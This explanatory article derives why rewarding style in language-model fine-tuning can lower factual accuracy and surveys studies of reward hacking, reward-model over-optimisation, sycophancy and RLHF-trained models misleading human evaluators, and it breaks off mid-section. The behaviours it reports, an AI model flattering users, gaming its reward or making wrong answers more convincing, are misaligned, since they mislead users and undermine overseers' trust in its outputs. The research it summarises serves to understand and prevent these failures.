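# How rewards for style can reduce factual accuracy when language models are fine-tuned

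## How style rewards enter fine-tuning, and what factual fidelity means

In fine-tuning, developers further train a language model that has already learned to predict text, usually to make it a useful assistant. Much of this training uses scores, some for whether an answer is right and others for its style, meaning how it reads (its length, warmth and polish) rather than what it asserts. An auxiliary reward is a score for a secondary quality such as style, added to the main score. Developers have good reasons to use auxiliary rewards, since a correct answer also needs to be readable to be useful. But training makes a model more likely to give answers that score well, and an answer can score well on style while getting the facts wrong.

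A reward model learns from human or machine preferences and scores a language model's answers during training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 to score replies to them. One misconception was that the sun, which is white, looks yellow from space. Some replies corrected the error, while others agreed with it and added confident detail, such as the sun's surface temperature and the wavelengths at which it shines most brightly. The persuasive falsehood outscored a one-line correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually beat the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions, including the one about the sun's colour, the falsehood still won 45% of the time.

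This was a stress test, since each false reply was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and most people would consider "I don't think that's right" a poor answer. Even so, both kinds of correction reject the same error, and the amount of explanation made a large difference to how well they did against the false replies.

### From preferences to behaviour

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for OpenAI's InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts. They then gathered preference data by having contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons.

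The usual way to fit a reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the real ones. One rater may pick A because it is correct and another because it is longer or friendlier, but the data record only that A won, not the reason.

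In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use it because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from. A model that strays too far can start reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

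*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on the simple solution to the penalised problem. In that solution, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. If two answers start equally likely and one earns 0.2 more reward, with β at 0.1, ideal training makes that answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, whether the extra reward came from accuracy or style. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains directly on preference pairs with no separate reward model. A preference for style in the pairs therefore reaches the assistant without first passing through a score that developers could inspect.

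Many recent reasoning models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage therefore depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

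Suppose that all 16 answers are correct and earn the same accuracy reward. Any remaining difference in score comes from the style term, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. Style bonuses spread over 0.01 of a point then produce the same advantages as bonuses spread over a whole point. That may be harmless on questions the model always gets right, but on questions it always gets wrong, training can teach only style. Some versions avoid this inflation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

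### Three routes for style

Style rewards enter fine-tuning most visibly as an explicit term added to the reward. In the earlier example about the sun, the correct reply might score 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for appeal, while the false reply scores 0 and 0.9. If appeal and accuracy have equal weight, the correct reply wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Doubling the weight on appeal makes the false reply win by 1.8 to 1.4, although neither reply has changed. The order flips when appeal has about 1.43 times the weight of accuracy.

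Real systems include rewards for style. DeepSeek-AI found that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language when training R1. In the company's own comparison, this reward slightly reduced performance, but the company accepted the loss because people found the result more readable. The loss was in general performance, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not measure lost factual accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models trained with GRPO, using a different length penalty for each of three levels of reasoning effort.

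Style can also be rewarded unintentionally, through a preference hidden in the ratings. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train a model on human judgements of long answers to questions. The average reward rose by 0.82, but the gain was only 0.02 when they compared answers of similar length, so almost all of the improvement came from writing more. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that better content does not explain. DeepSeek-AI tried to keep it out of R1's helpfulness reward model by choosing 66,000 preference pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall.

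Instructions to raters can also skew the training data. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when collecting training labels, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three preference datasets and reports that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, the size of the effect varied between datasets, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Not every set of ratings teaches flattery, so a suspected hidden preference has to be looked for in the specific dataset.

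Finally, developers can rewrite the training examples in a chosen style, such as a warm one, and run supervised fine-tuning on them. The model learns to imitate that style without any score comparing warm answers with cool ones, so this is not strictly a reward. It is relevant here because it has the same purpose and may have the same effect on accuracy. DeepSeek-AI did something close to this when it began R1's training with thousands of examples that showed a conversational style of thinking.

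Fine-tuning a model to imitate more accurate text may make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 2 model write biographies with and without retrieved documents. It made 15.9 errors per biography with the documents and 22.0 without them. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies made 23.7 errors per biography, against 21.8 for the other. They suggest that the more accurate biographies contained facts the model did not know, and that imitating them taught it to assert unfamiliar things. The gap is small and comes from a pilot study, but it means that researchers who rewrite examples for tone need to keep the facts fixed, or they cannot tell whether the tone or the facts caused a change in accuracy.

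### What counts as an accurate answer

Factual fidelity is the agreement of an answer's claims with the world, or with a source text where one is given. These two standards can conflict. If a newspaper article gets a date wrong, for example, a faithful summary repeats the error. Ouyang and colleagues measured truth about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured faithfulness by counting how often a model made up information when its task was to work only from a supplied text. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from.

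An answer can contain only true statements and still fail, either by leaving out something the user needed or by going off topic. Chen and colleagues describe a model that, when asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Models also sometimes agree with a user's error. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet in the request. One assistant discussed John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's when the request attributed it to her, though it correctly named Donne when asked who wrote the poem. A test with only neutral questions would miss this failure.

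A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Abstaining asserts nothing false, but whether it is desirable depends on whether the model could have answered. Researchers who report a score therefore have to state how it counts abstentions.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Long answers mix true and false statements, so marking a whole answer right or wrong gives little information about its accuracy. Researchers instead break the answer into claims and check each one. For example, a short biography might say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, studied in Paris, married Pierre Curie in 1895, discovered polonium and radium, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1910, and died in London. That makes ten claims, counting her birthplace, her birth year, the marriage, its date and each element separately. Eight are correct, but she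 won the chemistry prize in 1911 and died in France.

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, and detail level is the number of supported claims. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 80% and a detail level of eight. Detail level differs from length because a model can lengthen an answer by adding made-up claims.

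Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced what became the standard measure of factual precision. Their method splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in their experiments. The score measures support from the source rather than absolute truth, and in practice even "true of the world" usually means "in agreement with a reference". All facts have equal weight, so a wrong place of death counts as much as a wrong Nobel Prize. The average excludes responses in which the model declines to answer. In their tests, ChatGPT scored 58% and declined 14% of requests, while InstructGPT scored 42% and almost never declined, so some of ChatGPT's lead probably came from which requests it declined. They also found markedly lower precision later in an answer than earlier, which suggests that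 rewarding length could reduce precision.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changed two things. VeriScore, their scorer, extracts only claims that someone could verify, skipping advice, opinion and figures of speech, and checks them against Google Search results. It also adds a measure of recall, so that saying too little costs points. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, and the final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. K is the typical number of claims that models make on that kind of prompt. With K at 10, four possible answers about Curie compare like this:

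| Answer | Claims | Supported (detail level) | Factual precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography above | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.80 |
| A cautious version | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.46 |
| A padded version | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The cautious version scores highest on precision, and the padded version scores highest on detail level despite its eight unsupported claims. The original scores highest on F1. None of the three columns measures whether a claim is relevant, so none would reveal the problem with the immigration-law answer.

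Two cautions apply when reading VeriScore results. "Unsupported" does not mean false: when Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims, search results supported 55% of them and contradicted under 3%, and the rest were inconclusive. The target K also shifts between papers. Song and colleagues set it at the median number of claims extracted from the answers under comparison, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, so F1 scores from different studies may not be comparable. (The automatic scorers also make mistakes of their own.)

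### Quiet erosion

Developers can miss a loss of accuracy when the metrics they watch do not show it. The most common such metric is win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer. Lin and colleagues compared a conventionally fine-tuned model with one that they had trained with extra attention to facts. The second model won only 51.2% of comparisons on general instructions, but its factual precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher. A team that looked only at win rate would have had little reason to prefer either model. The best-known suspected case of such a loss in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

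More detailed scoring does not necessarily help. Some developers now reward models for satisfying rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a model whose coverage of the rubric rose sharply under such training while its grounding accuracy, which checks for unsupported statements, collapsed. A third measure, claim support, changed much less, so a team tracking only claim support and coverage could have missed most of the decline. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of medical prompts that test whether answers are appropriate. The score of a model twice the size fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Appropriateness covers more than factual accuracy, so false claims may not account for the whole decline.

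## Theory: when rewarding style lowers accuracy

Rewarding style makes a model give more often the more stylish of the answers it would have given without the reward. This lowers accuracy on a question if those answers tend to be false and raises it if they tend to be true. A short derivation makes this precise and gives the size of the effect.

### The covariance rule

Let T be an answer's score for truth and S its score for style, with weights wT and wS. The total reward is R = wT·T + wS·S. Let b be the coefficient of the KL penalty. (The previous section called it β, a letter that several papers below use for other quantities.) For a single prompt, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The goal of training is the π that maximises

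the average of R(y) − b·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), over answers drawn from π.

The previous section gave the solution in words, and Rafailov and colleagues derive it step by step. Because R equals b·log e^(R/b), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The expression becomes −b times the average of log(π(y) / (π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/b))). The denominator does not add up to one across all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper probability distribution and leaves behind a constant that training cannot affect. What remains is −b times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best possible π is the distribution itself:

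π(y) = π₀(y) · e^((wT·T(y) + wS·S(y))/b) / Z

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Ideal training therefore only changes the probabilities of answers that the model could already give, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward would be.

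Now raise wS slightly. The logarithm of each answer's probability changes at the rate (S(y) − average S)/b, so answers with more style than average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each change in probability by T and adding up the results gives

change in expected truth per unit of wS = Cov(T, S) / b

The covariance, Cov(T, S), is the average of T times S minus the product of their averages. It is negative when truer answers tend to have less style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version, in which T can be any bounded feature of an answer and S any reward. The covariance is calculated over the answers the model gives at the current weights, so its size, or even its sign, can change as the weight on style grows.

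When T is simply 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(T, S) = p(1 − p) × (average style of true answers − average style of false answers)

Here p is the share of answers that are true. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is right half the time and close to zero when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A style reward therefore lowers accuracy most on questions where the model gives a mix of true and false answers.

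Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the ideal result of fine-tuning unchanged. Estimating the covariance from answers pooled across prompts can therefore be misleading. A model may be both more fluent and more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, which would make style and accuracy positively correlated across the pool. Yet its more polished answers to each question may still be the less accurate ones, in which case a style reward would lower accuracy.

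### Four possible answers

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, one for each combination of true or false and plain or styled. An answer scores 1 point for being true and 1 for being styled. The model starts with the probabilities in the first column below, so it is right 60% of the time. Each weight in use equals b, so each point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by e, or about 2.72, before rescaling.

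| Answer | Start | Style reward only | Truth reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 50% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| True, styled | 10% | 16.1% | 13.4% | 24.5% |
| False, plain | 10% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| False, styled | 30% | 48.3% | 14.8% | 27.1% |
| Total true | 60% | 45.7% | 80.3% | 69.6% |

At the start, one in six true answers is styled, compared with three in four false ones. The covariance is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.167 − 0.75), or −0.14. If accuracy kept changing at that rate while wS rose from zero to b, it would fall by 14 points. It actually falls by 14.3 points because the covariance changes slightly as wS rises. Swapping the words "plain" and "styled" in the first column makes the covariance positive, and the style reward alone then raises accuracy from 60% to 71.8%.

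The last column is the one most likely to escape notice. Accuracy rises by almost ten points during training, so a developer who compares the model before and after sees an improvement. The cost shows up only next to a model trained on truth alone, which ends 10.7 points higher. With the weight on truth held at b, the weight on style would have to reach about 1.9b before accuracy fell back to its starting level. (A later section reworks the example with a gated reward, which pays for style only when the answer is true.)

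Some formal definitions of reward hacking exclude this case. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) treats a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal among the starting model's answers, and defines reward hacking as training on such a proxy that leaves the model worse on the true goal than when it started. In the example, the combined reward has a correlation of 0.46 with truth and accuracy rises, so the definition does not count this as hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on that definition and proves a lower bound on the true improvement. The bound rises with the proxy reward and its correlation with the true goal, and falls as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. This kind of guarantee can rule out a drop below the original 60%, but not the loss of the 10.7 points.

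Weakening the KL penalty by halving b, with both weights fixed, raises accuracy to 79.8% with both rewards and to 91.7% with the truth reward alone. Cutting b to a third raises it to 89.2% and 96.8% respectively. With both rewards, accuracy keeps rising because the top-scoring answer is both true and styled, and a weaker penalty lets the model produce it more often. This only works if the model can write such an answer. If the 10% for "true, styled" belonged to "true, plain" instead, the two equal rewards could never lift accuracy above two-thirds, however weak the penalty.

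### Qualities left out of the objective

In the example, style and truth conflict because of the answers the model happens to favour. They can also conflict because they compete for a limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several qualities of the world, which a constraint prevents from all rising together, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted quality ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could give up some of that quality to increase one in its objective.

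Their example is a recommendation system with four valued qualities: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best total is 20, with each quality at 5. If no quality can fall below zero, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each, nothing of the others, and a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped below its starting point, whichever two qualities the system optimised.

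Because of this initial rise, early results from a style reward can be encouraging. When the omitted qualities are plentiful, the gain elsewhere outweighs a small reduction in them. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the overall loss eventually grows past any limit. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns to each quality help satisfy the first condition.

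The model applies only partly to language models. In an answer limited to 100 words, reassurance and caveats compete for space, so a reward for reassurance may push out a needed caveat. But an answer can often become friendlier without losing any facts, and then the constraint doesn't force a trade-off. Accuracy also cannot fall below 0%, so the theorem's unlimited loss cannot literally occur here.

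Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the argument to qualities that the reward includes but undervalues. They adapt a model from economics in which workers shift effort towards the tasks that their employer can measure. For each quality, they compute an index:

index = λ × (weight in the reward / weight the designer gives it) + (1 − λ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than the designers' real aims, drives behaviour. For a quality that the reward omits, the index is 1 − λ. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that designers give accuracy a weight of 2 and user satisfaction a weight of 1, but the reward model gives each a weight of 1. The index is then 0.6 for accuracy, 1.0 for satisfaction and 0.2 for anything unmeasured. If all qualities are equally hard to produce, effort shifts from accuracy to satisfaction even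 though the reward measures both.

Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable and use it to explain both sycophancy and padded answers. Their conclusion depends on assuming that every quality draws on one fixed budget of effort and that evaluation always misses something. These assumptions imply that some distortion will occur, but not that it will be large.

### Over-optimising a reward model

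Most developers do not have a true score for accuracy, so they train against a reward model that only approximates what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of the effects. To avoid the expense of human raters, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

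The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Picking the best of n answers by proxy score: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy, and β controls the eventual decline. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose its formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

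The covariance rule explains why the gold score rises and then falls, at least for ideal training. The gold score improves while gold and proxy scores have a positive covariance among the model's current answers. It peaks when the covariance reaches zero and declines once the covariance turns negative. Answer length is one way the covariance can turn negative. Gao and colleagues describe a proxy that is trained on data in which longer answers were always better, and that keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen overlong answers in their other experiments.

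Random noise in the proxy score would not make the gold score decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. The observed decline therefore suggests a systematic error in the proxy, such as scoring longer answers too highly.

In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty stopped training earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

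Later work extended these results beyond the GPT-3 models that Gao and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance, but did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

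Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty is enough to protect quality. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and extreme errors are very rare, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. If extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can get an enormous reward while staying close to its starting behaviour and gaining no quality. Extreme errors seemed to be rare in the two reward models they tested. But they also note that error and quality do not appear to be independent in practice, and they are not independent when a reward favours a style that is associated with falsehood. In the four-answer example, the style score never exceeds 1, so there are no extreme errors, but rewarding style still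 lowers accuracy.

More preference data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, although log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. Under the pure square-root law, the 500-fold increase in data across this range raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The result also implies that developers should increase K in proportion to log M, because too large a K risks over-optimisation and too small a K leaves some of the data's benefit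 unused.

All these experiments treat the gold score or the judge as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture how human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If raters favour polish over accuracy, collecting more of their comparisons teaches the reward model that preference more precisely.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

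Shapira and colleagues start their analysis with the raters. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They then ask when training increases the share that agree. By the covariance rule, light training does so if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Under stronger training, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers is not enough to predict whether sycophancy will increase. The exact condition compares the average of e^(reward/b) in the two groups, which gives great weight to the highest rewards. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can therefore increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model splits between agreeing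 and correcting. If it almost always corrects the error, training has few agreeing answers to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the ratings. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. They average these log-odds over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately and data are unlimited, a positive average means that the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average, and a negative one means that it scores correcting answers higher.

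This measure can differ from a simple count of wins, because a few answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. Raters prefer agreement in most pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions from existing factual benchmarks, adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured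 agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because if optimisation generally produced flattery, sycophancy would have risen on both sets of prompts.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification. On prompts that contain a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. In the four-answer example, where only style is rewarded, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 0.58b on false answers, which brings accuracy back to 60%. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement (or, in the example, of falsehood), and training may reinforce answers that the detector misclassifies. The correction also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays that way.

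### Limits of the derivation

The covariance rule assumes that T measures truth correctly and that both scores stay fixed. In practice, T usually comes from an automatic checker that makes mistakes. If the checker overrates confident falsehoods, increasing its weight can lower actual accuracy, for the same reason that increasing the weight on style can. Scores can also change meaning during training, for example when a model starts producing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on.

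The rule also assumes full optimisation, but developers stop training early, and a model of limited size may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, also rescale rewards, which makes the effective weights on truth and style vary from one question to the next. The percentages in the example are therefore not reliable forecasts for a real training run. The sign of the covariance is a more dependable guide, as the experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggests, though strong optimisation can reverse it.

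Finally, the derivation treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit it learns on one kind of prompt can spread to others. Suppose developers reward warmth only in casual conversations that contain no factual claims. Truth does not vary between the answers, so the covariance is zero and the rule predicts no loss of accuracy. But the model might learn to avoid contradicting people, and later agree with a user who is wrong about a medicine. The formula leaves out such effects, so their size has to be measured in experiments, including those on warm tone described later.

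## Studies of human raters and reward models: what they prefer when style and accuracy conflict

The calculations above took the style reward as given. In practice, developers often train on nothing but overall judgements of which answer is better, and a style reward comes in with them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write a reward model's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias(c)

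Here c is a measurable feature of the answer, such as its length or formatting. The bias term acts like the style weight in the covariance rule, except that nobody set it deliberately. It can come from raters, who may overlook errors in well-written answers, or from the reward model, which may amplify a weak pattern in the raters' choices.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to check answers for ten kinds of error. A second group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of a supplied text did. A model trained on such ratings would lose more reward for declining to answer than for answering incorrectly.

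Ratings alone do not show whether people forgave the errors or never noticed them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of about 60 answers per instruction. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
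|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in uncertain answers, about a fifth of that rate in ordinary answers and less than a tenth in authoritative ones. Complex wording made no significant difference to how many factual errors they marked. The samples are too small to show that the authoritative answers were less accurate than the ordinary ones, since the difference is two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger, although the researchers admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

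The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for checking two answers, at a typical rate of over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair. Their overall impressions also affected their fact-checking. When shown an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though being off topic does not make a statement false.

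### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues examined which features of an answer predict human preference. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They then trained a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

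Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between persuasive false replies and corrections with explanations, using the misconceptions described earlier. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so their mistakes seem to come more from being persuaded than from enjoying flattery.

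Three years later, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, repeated the search in three datasets and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 result, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. This gap of 10.6 percentage points was the largest of the three. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

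The datasets differ more sharply when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. When the stakes were high, the overall preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The Meta researchers suggest that the rating task explains part of this. Chatbot Arena visitors may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment asks people to compare answers in a study of values. The datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task.

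### What happens after training on approval

If raters miss errors in convincing answers, training on their judgements could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write tests and run the code.

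For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward model built from general Chatbot Arena preferences. They lacked enough ratings to do this for programs. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

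| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positives before training | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator judged correct. Wen and colleagues counted these only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Laziness cannot explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds) than on those it wrote before (540 seconds).

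Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented statistics were more believable. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators tended to test the code instead of following its logic. One of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

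As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the same training method worked well with a good one. The programming result is less closely connected to style, because its reward was a crude test of correctness and didn't include ratings of how the code read.

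Accuracy stayed roughly level in that study, but it can also fall. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where the customer can see only prices and must ask an assistant about everything else. They varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information about it. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

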